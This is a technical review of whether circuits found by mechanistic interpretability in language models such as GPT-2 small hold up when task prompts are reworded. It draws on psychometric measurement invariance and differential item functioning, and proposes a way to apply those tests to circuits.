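# Testing whether interpretability findings survive changes in how a task is worded

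## How mechanisms are found in language models, and what counts as rewording a task

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Its findings about language models, which predict the next piece of a text, usually have the form "the model does this task with these components". Researchers reach these findings by running a model on a set of prompts, usually generated from a handful of sentence templates, so a finding may reflect the wording of the templates rather than the task. A related problem in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, is that test questions can work differently for different groups of people. Psychometricians check for this formally with tests of measurement invariance and differential item functioning.

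### One task in many sentences

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary", because John is the giver and the recipient has to be the other person. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher score than the giver's 99.3% of the time.

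Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and used a program to generate the 100,000 sentences, filling the slots in each template from a list of 100 first names and a short list of common places and objects. Each template comes in two name orders. If A is the recipient and B is the giver, the names in the sentence above, including the answer, follow the pattern ABBA. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which follows the pattern BABA, and the answer is still "Mary". Other templates change the surrounding words, as in "Then, John and Mary had a long argument. Afterwards John said to", where the answer is also "Mary".

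Most people would call all of this one task, and one simple procedure solves it: list the names in the sentence, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. The procedure doesn't depend on stores or on which name comes first. Experiments on the model's internals are needed to find out whether its computation depends on either.

### How researchers search for a circuit

GPT-2 small, like most current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Two kinds of component read from the residual stream and add their results to it. An attention head moves information between positions, so a head working at the final "to" can use information from "Mary" earlier in the text. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers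 at one position without using those at other positions. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

Every component adds its output to the same stream, so that output can reach any later component. Researchers represent this as a graph, with components as nodes and these connections as edges. They look for a circuit, a small part of the graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task.

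The basic tool is patching, which needs two inputs. The clean input is the sentence being studied. The corrupted input is similar, but the clue that determines the answer is missing or reversed. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) changed the giver, so that the sentence ends in "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Wang and colleagues instead put in three unrelated names, which leaves no single right answer.

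The experimenter runs the model on both inputs and stores the activations, the numbers that each component outputs. Then comes a third run, on the clean input, in which one edge carries its stored value from the corrupted run while everything else proceeds as normal. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls sharply, that edge was carrying something the task needs. In the notation of Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, slightly simplified, the effect of an edge e is

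S(e) = Y(clean input, e at its corrupted value) − Y(clean input, e at its clean value)

where Y is some measure of the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". One can also go the other way and restore a single clean value in a corrupted run. Overwriting a clean value tests whether a component is necessary, and restoring one tests whether it is sufficient, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explain.

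Wang and colleagues searched by hand, starting at the output and tracing back which heads feed which, and ended with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a group called the name movers copies the remaining name to the output. When they disabled all the name movers at once, other heads took over the copying and the logit difference fell by only 5%, so this model has more than one way to reach the same answer.

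Neither finding circuits by hand nor patching every edge on every prompt scales well. ACDC (automated circuit discovery) still uses patching but automates the search, going through the graph and dropping each edge whose removal barely changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching an edge instead of measuring it. It multiplies the change in the edge's activation between the two inputs by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation. Two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for all edges. Because a gradient describes only the local rate of change, the estimate can be inaccurate where the response is curved. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) therefore averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, refine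 this with a method called CEAP, which weights each gradient by how much the activation actually changes over that part of the path.

Because an edge's score on one prompt applies only to that prompt, researchers studying a task average each edge's score over a dataset, often of hundreds or thousands of prompts, and keep the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that still reached 80% of the full model's performance; others fix the number of edges in advance. Averaging and selection both lose information relevant to wording. If a dataset has equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts, an edge that scores 1 on every ABBA prompt and 0 on every BABA prompt averages 0.5, the same as an edge that scores 0.5 on every prompt. Selection then either keeps or drops each edge, so a small change in scores can remove an edge that was just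 above the cut-off.

### Faithfulness and overlap

The usual check on a circuit is its faithfulness. The experimenter runs the model with every edge outside the circuit held at its corrupted value, so that information about the clean input can travel only through the circuit. Wu and colleagues then divide the circuit's effect by the full model's effect:

faithfulness = [M(circuit, clean) − M(circuit, corrupted)] / [M(full model, clean) − M(full model, corrupted)]

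where M is again an output measure. Suppose the full model's logit difference rises from −3 on the corrupted input to +3 on the clean one, an effect of 6, and the circuit alone takes it from −3 to +2.4, an effect of 5.4. Its faithfulness is 0.9. The ideal is 1. A value well above 1 is a failure too, since the circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the model whose behaviour it should explain. Wang and colleagues, who compared the clean logit differences directly, found that their circuit reached 87% of the full model's.

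Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the same circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that that figure depends on seemingly small choices, such as whether to overwrite whole components or single edges, and whether to overwrite them with an average value or with the value from one corrupted prompt. Some combinations gave a median well over 100%. Faithfulness was also systematically higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, a difference hidden by averaging over both.

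The ratio is also unreliable when the full model hardly responds to a prompt, because the denominator is then close to zero. Wu and colleagues found one such case among sentences that test subject-verb agreement. The circuit for that sentence missed the ideal value of 1 by as much as 20, while the circuits for most other sentences from the same template scored well. A circuit can therefore score poorly on a new wording just because the model responds weakly to that wording.

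Faithfulness concerns what a circuit does. To compare which edges two circuits contain, most studies use the Jaccard index, the number of edges that the two share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 contain 140 different edges between them, so the index is 60/140 = 0.43. To score 0.8, they would have to share 89 of their 100 edges. Chance adds almost nothing to the score, because two random sets of 100 edges from a graph of 30,000 share a third of an edge on average. The index also depends on circuit size, so a 100-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 200-edge circuit scores only 0.5. Every edge counts the same, whether it carries most of the effect or hardly any.

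### Grades of rewording

Rewordings range from a changed phrase to a translation. A human reader might rank them like this, from small to large:

| What changes | Example | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase | "went to the store" becomes "were working at the office" | The names, their order and the answer |
| Word order | "Mary and John" becomes "John and Mary" | Every word, and the answer |
| Field labels | "Sentence 1:" becomes "Text A:" | The content under the labels, and the answer |
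| Answer format | A rating from 1 to 5 becomes yes or no | The content, but not the token that the model must output |
| Language | An English sentence becomes its Spanish translation | The meaning, and few of the tokens |

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) tests IOI prompts with every combination of the two name orders and 15 surface wordings. A separate experiment compares English prompts with Spanish, French and Portuguese ones. The changes that people consider largest need not be the ones that affect a model's circuits most. In the paper's results, GPT-2 small's circuits depend mainly on name order, while those of Pythia-160M, another small model, depend more on surface wording.

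Changes of label and answer format come up when people use a language model to judge other texts. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) varied the phrasing of the instruction, the names of the prompt's fields and the answer format. The answer format can change the verdict. For example, Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A new answer format also always changes part of the circuit, because a circuit runs through to the output token. Its last steps must differ when the output is "No" instead of "3", whether or not the earlier steps that form the judgement change.

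Replacing Mary, John, the store and the bottle with other names and things in a fixed template resamples the data without rewording the task, but a new search will usually still return a somewhat different circuit. The size of that difference is the resampling baseline, and rewording has an effect of its own only to the extent that it changes the circuit by more than this baseline. Méloux and colleagues estimate the baseline by drawing 100 new datasets, with replacement, from the original one, and they treat paraphrasing as a separate condition. Feldhus and colleagues compare circuits from two halves of the same data.

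The baseline excludes the effect of wording only when all the prompts come from a single template. The IOI dataset mixes 15 templates in two name orders, so redrawing prompts from the whole set also changes how many come from each template. The baseline then includes some of the effect of wording, which makes a real effect of rewording look smaller than it is.

### Three explanations of a changed finding

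If a researcher rewords the prompts, repeats the search and gets a different circuit, one explanation is that the model computes the answer differently for the two wordings. Franco and colleagues describe such a case in GPT-2 small. In BABA sentences, earlier heads mark the recipient as the second item of a pair, and one of the name movers uses that mark. In ABBA sentences the recipient comes first, so that mark can't identify it, and the same name mover depends on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. A list of components alone wouldn't show the difference, because the same head copies the name in both cases. If two wordings rely on different computations, a circuit found with one should do worse than the full model on prompts in the other, at least where the circuit leaves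 out something the other wording needs.

The search may also be noisy. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean, and with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. A cut-off applied to averages of such scores will include some edges by chance. For some prompts in *Query Circuits* (2025), EAP-IG failed to find a circuit that recovered the model's performance, but it found a small circuit that did when the search started from a paraphrase of the same prompt. The paraphrase's circuit also worked on the original prompt, so the model had a usable circuit for that prompt and the first search had missed it. Someone who compared only the two edge lists might instead conclude that the paraphrase had its own mechanism.

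More data reduces this kind of noise, but the search may still return different circuits. When a model can compute an answer in several ways, several subgraphs can be equally faithful, and an algorithm that prunes edges has to keep some of their edges and drop others. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that discovery methods draw from a class of interchangeable circuits. If they are right, two edge lists can differ greatly even when the model computes the same thing.

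The remaining explanation is that the rewording changed the task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" between the two halves of an IOI sentence. A person would still answer "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so crossing out repeated names no longer works. GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12. Nainani and colleagues treat such sentences as variants of the prompt format. Wang and colleagues had used very similar ones as adversarial examples, built to make the model fail, and on those it preferred the giver's name 23% of the time. The task is the same if it is defined by the correct answer, but not if it is defined by the method of reaching that answer.

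The corrupted input can also change the task, though less visibly. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the corrupted input replaces a name with a random one, the search targets whatever makes the model choose the right name over a random name, which is not quite the same as producing the right name. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about the values used to overwrite activations. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the part that computes this. Averages over similar sentences preserve that information, so the circuit can leave that part out. A researcher who rewords the clean prompts has to write new corrupted ones to match, and if the new pairs differ in a way the original pairs didn't, the searches before and after rewording have different targets.

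Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding these disputes by defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This definition may be useful for steering a model, where it helps to know which prompts an intervention will affect. But it cannot be used to test whether a mechanism survives rewording, because a prompt that engaged a different circuit would by definition be a different task, so no mechanism could ever fail. The test needs a definition of task that does not depend on the circuit. The only one available is human judgment, by which two prompts pose the same task if a person would say they are requests for the same thing.

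## Measurement invariance and differential item functioning in psychometrics

Psychometricians ask a similar question about whether a test measures the same thing in two groups of people. Nobody can observe mathematical ability directly, so psychologists treat it as a latent variable, which they infer from answers to several questions, or items. Suppose a mathematics test consists of word problems, and one group of pupils is still learning the language of the test. Psychologists can't tell from the total score alone whether these pupils' lower scores come from weaker mathematics or slower reading.

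### Meredith's definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, takes over a definition from the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh and works out its consequences. A test is measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for every combination of values that can occur. Here x stands for a person's item scores, w for the person's value on the latent variable and v for the group. F is the distribution of scores given whatever stands after the bar. Among people with the same w, then, knowing someone's group does not help to predict their answers.

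The definition allows the groups to differ in w. If one school teaches more algebra, its pupils should score higher on an algebra test. But the definition requires that the scores of equally able pupils not depend on which school they attend.

A test is invariant only with respect to a particular grouping. Meredith points out that a test could be invariant between men and women but not once each sex is divided by age. Invariance is also hard to check, because it concerns the whole distribution of scores at every value of an unobserved variable. Researchers therefore assume a model of how this latent variable produces the scores and ask which of the model's parameters are the same in every group.

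### Four levels of invariance

The usual choice is the factor model. In group g, the item scores are

x = τ_g + Λ_g η + ε

where η is the latent variable (w in the definition above). Each item has a loading in Λ_g, the number of points by which its score rises per unit of η, and an intercept in τ_g, its expected score when η is zero. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the answer, both random error and whatever is peculiar to that item. If there are several latent variables, Λ_g becomes a table with a row for each item and a column for each variable. Many of its entries are zero, because most items reflect only one or two of the variables.

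The model implies an average and a covariance matrix for the scores in each group:

mean of x = τ_g + Λ_g κ_g

covariance of x = Λ_g Φ_g Λ_gᵀ + Θ_g

Here κ_g and Φ_g are the mean and variance of η in group g, and Θ_g contains the residual variances. The data supply the left-hand sides, and a program estimates the parameters on the right. Each successive level of invariance holds more of those parameters equal across groups.

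| Level | What has to be equal | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which latent variable, and the signs of the loadings | The general structure of the answers, but no amounts |
| Metric (or weak) | The loadings as well | How much people vary on the latent variable, and how strongly latent variables are related |
| Scalar (or strong) | The intercepts as well | The groups' averages on the latent variable |
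| Strict | The residual variances as well | The chances of equally able people under a cut-off score |

A single item can illustrate why each step matters. Suppose its expected score is 2 + η in group A. If it is 2 + 0.5η in group B, metric invariance fails. Scores in B will be less spread out even if η varies equally in both groups, because a given difference in η changes the expected score only half as much in B. If the expected score in B is instead 3 + η, the loadings are equal and differences within each group are the right size. But members of B are expected to score one point higher than members of A with the same η, so B's average will be a point higher even when the two groups have the same distribution of η.

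Meredith's argument for strict invariance is based on hiring and admissions. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally qualified, with an expected test score of 50, and an employer accepts anyone who scores above 60. If the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points in one group and 10 in the other, about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second will pass. Equally qualified people can therefore have very different chances of being accepted even when loadings and intercepts are identical across groups. Meredith considered strict invariance essential for anyone who uses tests in practice, while scalar invariance could be enough for a scientist comparing groups.

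*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that even strict invariance does not ensure that two people with the same score have the same expected η, which is what a psychologist comparing two completed tests needs. Scalar invariance means only that two people with the same η have the same expected score. Because scores contain error, the best estimate of a person's η lies somewhere between the score and the average of that person's group. Equal scores from groups with different averages therefore lead to different estimates.

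If a test is reliable, people from different groups who get the same score differ only slightly in their expected level of the trait. Sočan reanalysed a questionnaire on psychological resilience that met scalar invariance between people with more and less education. The more educated group was 0.34 standard deviations higher on the latent variable, and its scores had a reliability of 0.79. If one person from each group scores at the less educated group's average, the difference in their expected resilience under Sočan's formula is 0.34 × (1 − 0.79), or about 0.07 standard deviations.

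### Fitting and comparing the models

Researchers usually begin with the configural model and add constraints step by step. For each model, a program searches for the parameter values whose implied means and covariances are closest to the observed ones. It reports the remaining misfit as a chi-square statistic, whose degrees of freedom equal the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters.

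The metric model is the configural model with the loadings held equal, so it is nested in the configural model and can never fit better. If the loadings really are equal, the increase in chi-square should be no larger than chance would produce for that many added restrictions. Klopp and Klößner (2023), in *Scaling Metric Measurement Invariance Models*, describe the standard sequence, which is to check that the configural model fits, check that the metric model fits, and then test the difference between them. The same comparison between the metric and scalar models tests whether the intercepts are equal.

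Meredith's example used the scores of 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old, on 12 cognitive tests. One model had three latent abilities, with loadings and residual variances equal for both sexes but separate intercepts for some of the tests. It fitted acceptably, with a chi-square of 143.27 on 129 degrees of freedom. Meredith then held all the intercepts equal, so that any difference between the sexes had to come from the three abilities. Chi-square rose by 47.78, to 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom. If the intercepts were in fact equal, the increase for those 8 extra degrees of freedom would exceed 15.5 only one time in twenty.

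The tests with unequal intercepts included general information, timed arithmetic, mental rotation of cards and a puzzle-assembly task. Meredith attributed the difference in general information to the men's better education but had no explanation for the difference in puzzle assembly.

The difference test has a well-known weakness. Chi-square is roughly the misfit per person multiplied by the number of people, so a discrepancy that adds 3 to it in a sample of 500 adds about 60 in a sample of 10,000. In a large enough survey, every trivial difference is significant. Many researchers therefore look at how much a fit index changes. The most common one is the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures misfit relative to a baseline model in which the items are unrelated:

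CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of the baseline)

Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, traces the usual rule to Chen's 2007 proposal. Under this rule, a researcher may accept the tighter model if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA, an index of misfit per degree of freedom, rises by no more than 0.015.

This rule can contradict the chi-square test, and different indices can contradict each other. In *Assessing the Measurement Equivalence of a set of Items*, Braeken and van Laar give an example using three passages from a children's reading test, which the test's writers meant to be interchangeable. They compare passages instead of groups of people, but use the same sort of nested models. Requiring all three passages to measure with equal precision raised chi-square by 11.5 for 2 degrees of freedom, about twice the critical value at the 5% level. The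 CFI fell only from 0.907 to 0.902, well within the rule's limit, and the RMSEA improved.

Braeken and van Laar's larger complaint is that neither kind of test shows how much the items differ in practically meaningful units. In their data, the loadings were off by about 4% on average, and the estimated average reading speed was between 67.4 and 67.8 words per minute whichever model they used. A researcher could reasonably ignore differences this small, although the chi-square test rejected every model that required some form of equality.

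When a level of invariance fails, usually only some of the items are responsible. Under partial invariance, the researcher lets the loadings or intercepts of those items differ between groups and holds the rest equal. The equal items put both groups on one scale, so the model can still estimate the groups' averages. For example, *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993), which compares mood ratings from Minnesota and China, treats full or partial invariance as the way to establish a common scale.

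Surveys of many countries rarely reach full scalar invariance. Bratt describes an automated method by Asparouhov and Muthén that looks, for each parameter, for the largest set of countries in which it is approximately equal. Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if no more than 20% of the parameters differ, and later allowed more. The method picks out the exceptions from the same data it uses to fit the model, so some of them may be accidents of the sample. A new sample from the same populations could be used to check whether they recur.

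### Differential item functioning

Educational tests draw on large banks of items, mostly scored as right or wrong, and their developers need to evaluate each item individually. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. DIF means that a single item violates Meredith's condition.

A difference in raw percentages is not enough to show DIF. For example, 40% of weaker pupils and 80% of stronger pupils might get an item right, whatever their group. If three quarters of group A are strong and three quarters of group B are weak, 70% of A and 50% of B will answer correctly. The item has no DIF, because the gap disappears when we compare pupils of equal ability.

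DIF is uniform if one group has an advantage by about the same factor at every level of ability. In the factor model, this corresponds to a difference in intercepts. DIF is non-uniform if the advantage depends on ability, which corresponds to a difference in loadings. In the extreme case, the item favours one group among weak test takers and the other among strong ones.

The Mantel-Haenszel method is the standard way to detect uniform DIF. It divides test takers into strata of similar ability, usually by total test score, and compares the groups within each stratum. By convention, the reference group is the one that might have an advantage, often the majority, and the focal group is the one that might be at a disadvantage. The table below shows an example item with two strata and 100 people from each group in each stratum.

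| Stratum | Reference right / wrong | Focal right / wrong | Reference right × focal wrong ÷ total | Focal right × reference wrong ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | 40 / 60 | 25 / 75 | 40 × 75 ÷ 200 = 15 | 25 × 60 ÷ 200 = 7.5 |
| Higher ability | 80 / 20 | 65 / 35 | 80 × 35 ÷ 200 = 14 | 65 × 20 ÷ 200 = 6.5 |
| Sum | | | 29 | 14 |

The common odds ratio is 29/14 = 2.07. At equal ability, the odds of a right answer are about twice as high in the reference group as in the focal group. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, converts this ratio to its own scale of item difficulty, the delta scale:

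D = −2.35 × ln(2.07) = −1.71

A negative value means that the item favours the reference group. ETS sorts items into three classes by the size and statistical significance of D (Maeda and Lu, 2025, *Finding Words Associated with DIF*). Items are class A (negligible DIF) if the absolute value of D is below 1 or D is not significantly different from zero. They are class C (large DIF) if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are class B. The thresholds of 1 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9.

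The item above has a D of −1.71, which is large enough for class C. But with 400 test takers the standard error of D is about 0.53, so D is clearly different from zero but not significantly beyond −1, which puts the item in class B. With three times as many people and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to about 0.30 and the item would move to class C. Sample size limits the whole method in practice, because according to Maeda and Lu the method needs at least hundreds of people per group for each item.

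Pooling the strata into one ratio can also hide non-uniform DIF. If the focal group's result in the higher stratum were 90/10 instead of 65/35, the reference group would have twice the odds of the focal group among weaker test takers, while the focal group would have more than twice the odds of the reference group among stronger ones. Yet the common odds ratio would be only 1.15 and D would be −0.33, which would put the item in class A.

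Logistic regression deals with this by giving the two kinds of DIF separate terms:

log odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁s + b₂g + b₃sg

Here, s is the ability score, and g is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The DIF is uniform if b₂ differs from zero and b₃ does not, and non-uniform if b₃ differs from zero. As with the factor models, the analyst fits the equation with and without each term and tests whether including the term improves the fit.

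With s set to 0 for the lower stratum and 1 for the higher, the original item has b₂ = −0.69 and b₃ = −0.07, which is almost pure uniform DIF. The altered version has the same b₂, but its b₃ is 1.50. With a full range of scores, the method assumes that the log odds rise linearly with s.

### The anchor problem

Every method so far compares people of equal ability, usually as measured by the test being checked. Suppose each item is harder for the focal group by the same amount, perhaps because the instructions are in an unfamiliar dialect. Focal pupils then score lower on each item and in total. The analysis matches them with weaker pupils from the reference group, who do about equally well on every item, so it detects no DIF.

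The factor model has the same blind spot. For any number c,

τ + Λκ = (τ − Λc) + Λ(κ + c)

so raising a group's average on the latent variable by c and lowering its intercepts to match leaves the expected scores exactly as they were. No amount of data can decide between the two descriptions. Something has to fix the scale, and in practice it is the assumption that certain items, the anchor items, work alike in all groups.

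Two choices of anchors can both fit the average scores perfectly and still lead to opposite conclusions about which group the items are unfair to. Suppose a test has five items with equal loadings of 1, and group B scores on average 1 point lower than group A on the first four and 3 points lower on the fifth. If the first four items are the anchors, B is 1 point lower on the latent variable and the fifth item is unfair to B by 2 points. If the fifth item is the anchor, B is 3 points lower on the latent variable and the other four items are each unfair to A by 2 points.

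Most analysts would prefer the first account because they assume that most items are probably fair. In a common procedure based on this assumption, they match people on the total score, remove the items that show DIF, and match again on the remaining items until the list of items stops changing. This works well if a few items are faulty, but if most items share the same fault, it removes the good ones.

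Loadings also have an anchor problem, because the unit of the latent variable is as arbitrary as its zero point. Klopp and Klößner prove that a model in which only one item's loading is equal across groups is equivalent to the configural model, so we can't test the invariance of one loading by itself. If two items have loadings of 1 and 2 in group A and 1 and 1 in group B, the data show that the ratio has changed but not which item changed.

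### Forty-two thousand school items

A DIF flag means that an item behaves differently from the items used to measure ability. The cause could be a fault in the item or a real difference between the groups in something the item was meant to test.

Maeda and Lu looked for reasons for DIF in an unusually large set of 42,180 English and mathematics items, which schools in 20 US states and territories had tried out on pupils from 2013 to 2023. For eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys or pupils with and without disabilities, they trained a language model to predict each item's DIF from its text. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of the input, to find which words shifted the prediction towards one group or the other.

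The predictions were best for DIF between girls and boys, where the text accounted for 32% of the variance, and worst for DIF between Native American and White pupils, where it accounted for 4%. Words associated with an advantage for girls included "narrator", "summarize", "feelings" and "evidence", while those associated with an advantage for boys included "growth", "decay", "rounded" and "number". Most of the leading words were ordinary vocabulary from the two school subjects.

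Maeda and Lu attribute the flags to the English test measuring several skills at once. Girls tend to write better than boys with the same total score, so those boys must do better on the rest of the test. There are fewer writing items than other items, so the writing items stand out and are flagged. But the test is supposed to include writing, and removing those items would make it a worse test of English. A few words did look irrelevant to the subjects, including the names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron", which were associated with an advantage for White pupils.

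This evidence is suggestive, since Maeda and Lu interpreted lists of words and did not rewrite items to see whether the DIF disappeared. They warn that the associations are correlations, and that a phrase such as "read the following story" might only mark items that involve reading stories, which one group does better. The word attributions were also noisy. When they trained the gender model twice from different random starting points, the attributions correlated at only about 0.6. The items had also already passed a fairness review, so crude bias would have been rare. The word list from an unreviewed item bank might show clearer signs of bias.

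The explanation fits Meredith's theoretical account, in which apparent item bias can arise when groups differ on minor latent variables that a one-dimensional model leaves out. Adding more items of the same kind can then make the bias disappear. For instance, if the 12 cognitive tests had included three or four tests of arithmetic, the sex difference in the timed arithmetic test might have appeared as a difference on a separate arithmetic factor instead of an unequal intercept. The test's designers have to decide whether the minor variable belongs in the test, because DIF statistics cannot settle that question.

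### Is invariance necessary for a valid comparison?

Many methodologists treat scalar invariance as a precondition for comparing group averages. Without it, researchers may be comparing "chopsticks with forks", a phrase Bratt quotes from one review. International surveys have difficulty meeting this standard, and some people who work with them have rejected it. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, still lists the requirement as disputed.

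Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that tests of measurement invariance fail because survey questions have a lowest and a highest possible answer. When a country's average is close to either end, its answers have little room to vary. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. It is 0.25 when half say yes and less than 0.05 when 95% do. Items that hardly vary cannot covary much, so their relations to each other will differ between a country near the end of the scale and a country in the middle. Because this arithmetic is the same in every culture, Welzel and colleagues deny that non-invariance proves that people in different countries understand the questions differently.

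Welzel and colleagues also question whether the factor model suits their subject. In that model, the latent variable produces the answers, so the answers should correlate. An index can instead be defined as the sum of its parts. Bratt's example is a survey of alcohol consumption, where it makes sense to add up beer and wine whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. Welzel and colleagues would judge the comparability of such an index by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts.

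In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reject each of these points. They find no sufficient theoretical argument for treating values as sums of their parts, and they note that such indices are harder to validate. They reply that factor models for ordered answer categories, which do not treat the answers as continuous quantities, already solve the problem at the ends of the scale. They also consider the proposed alternative circular, because checking whether an index is related to, say, democracy across countries already assumes that its values are comparable across those countries. They show with two examples that ignoring violations of invariance can substantially distort conclusions.

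Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration of the claim about closed-ended scales. The proof mainly addresses the standard factor model, so it does not by itself refute Meuleman and colleagues' reply about ordered categories.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke, two other critics whom Bratt discusses, object on different grounds. They treat invariance as the absence of interactions between items and groups, and argue that an average can be meaningful even when there are interactions. Medical researchers, for example, report the average effect of a drug even though it helps some patients more than others. Robitzsch and Lüdtke also argue that the set of items defines what a test measures, so dropping an item or giving it separate parameters means the test measures something else.

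In a study of many countries, partial invariance can mean comparing Poland with Germany on one set of items and Poland with Austria on another. The alternatives each rely on an assumption about the pattern of differential item functioning that researchers cannot test with a short questionnaire, such as that a few items differ a lot, or that all items differ a little in both directions. Robitzsch and Lüdtke still want evidence that items are equivalent, such as a sound translation, but they don't think a statistical test can provide it.

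Part of this disagreement is about which quantity to compare. In the five-item example, group B was 1 point lower on four items and 3 points lower on the fifth. B is therefore 1.4 points lower on average on this test, and that comparison does not require invariance. B's gap on an ability that other tests would also measure could be 1, 1.4 or 3 points, depending on which items one trusts. Meuleman and colleagues are right that a claim about this ability needs an assumption of comparability, but Robitzsch and Lüdtke are also right that the invariance test does not supply that assumption, because of the anchor problem.

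Averaging over a whole country cancels out random errors but not a shift in an item's intercept, because the shift affects everyone in the country in the same direction. This counts against another argument from Welzel and colleagues, as Bratt describes it, that averaging removes the problem because individual errors cancel out.

Bratt tested how much the choice of scoring method matters in practice, using questions on social and political trust from the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Simple averages of the answers gave practically the same results for the countries as factor scores that allowed for non-invariance. This supports using simple averages to describe countries, though Bratt cautions that they can make the results look more certain than they are. Agreement between the scores cannot show that the countries are comparable, because a shift that affected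 every trust question in one country would change both kinds of score. Bratt also checked whether an invariance test would detect a known incomparability between countries, and concluded that passing such a test does not guarantee equivalent measurement.

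## Applying the invariance levels to a mechanism inside a model

To use these tests on a language model, a researcher has to decide what stands in for the person, the item, the latent variable and the group. There are at least two sensible ways to do this. The researcher can test whether a metric such as faithfulness has the same meaning on different prompts, or whether the mechanism itself, the model's computation, works the same way when the wording changes.

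| In psychometrics | Testing the yardstick | Testing the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A circuit | A task instance, such as John giving Mary a bottle |
| Item | A prompt on which the circuit gets a score | A component's effect or a probe's reading |
| Latent variable | How good the circuit is | The fact that decides the answer, such as who the recipient is |
| Group | A task or a prompt distribution | A wording |

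The yardstick test comes from Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 online framework for judging claims about circuits. The mechanism test is original to this report and is not an established method. It applies Meredith's definition and the factor model to quantities that interpretability researchers already measure. The numerical examples below are also original and use invented numbers.

### Testing the yardstick

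Mechanistic Validity deals with claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". It sorts the evidence for such a claim under five types of validity, which concern whether the mechanism is a coherent concept, the measurements are trustworthy, the component really does the computation, the finding generalizes, and the interpretation fits the evidence. A circuit gets a separate verdict on each type and no overall score. According to Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, no published circuit has yet satisfied all five, and treating a single prompt distribution as the whole phenomenon is a common mistake.

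Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* gives an example in which one circuit scores 0.85 for faithfulness on IOI and another scores 0.85 on subject-verb agreement. If IOI prompts vary less, 0.85 may be easier to reach there, and the equal scores would not mean that the circuits are equally good. F07 gives the factor model and its levels but doesn't specify what the model's persons and items are when it is applied to circuits. Its rules involve comparing rankings of circuits and finding prompts that function differently, so the circuits must be the persons and the prompts the items.

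The test scores a set of circuits under several conditions and checks whether they rank in the same order, without fitting the factor model. A rank correlation above 0.9 counts as strong invariance, one between 0.7 and 0.9 as partial invariance, and anything lower as a violation. A separate DIF analysis is supposed to check whether absolute scores are comparable, with a warning if it flags more than 20% of the items.

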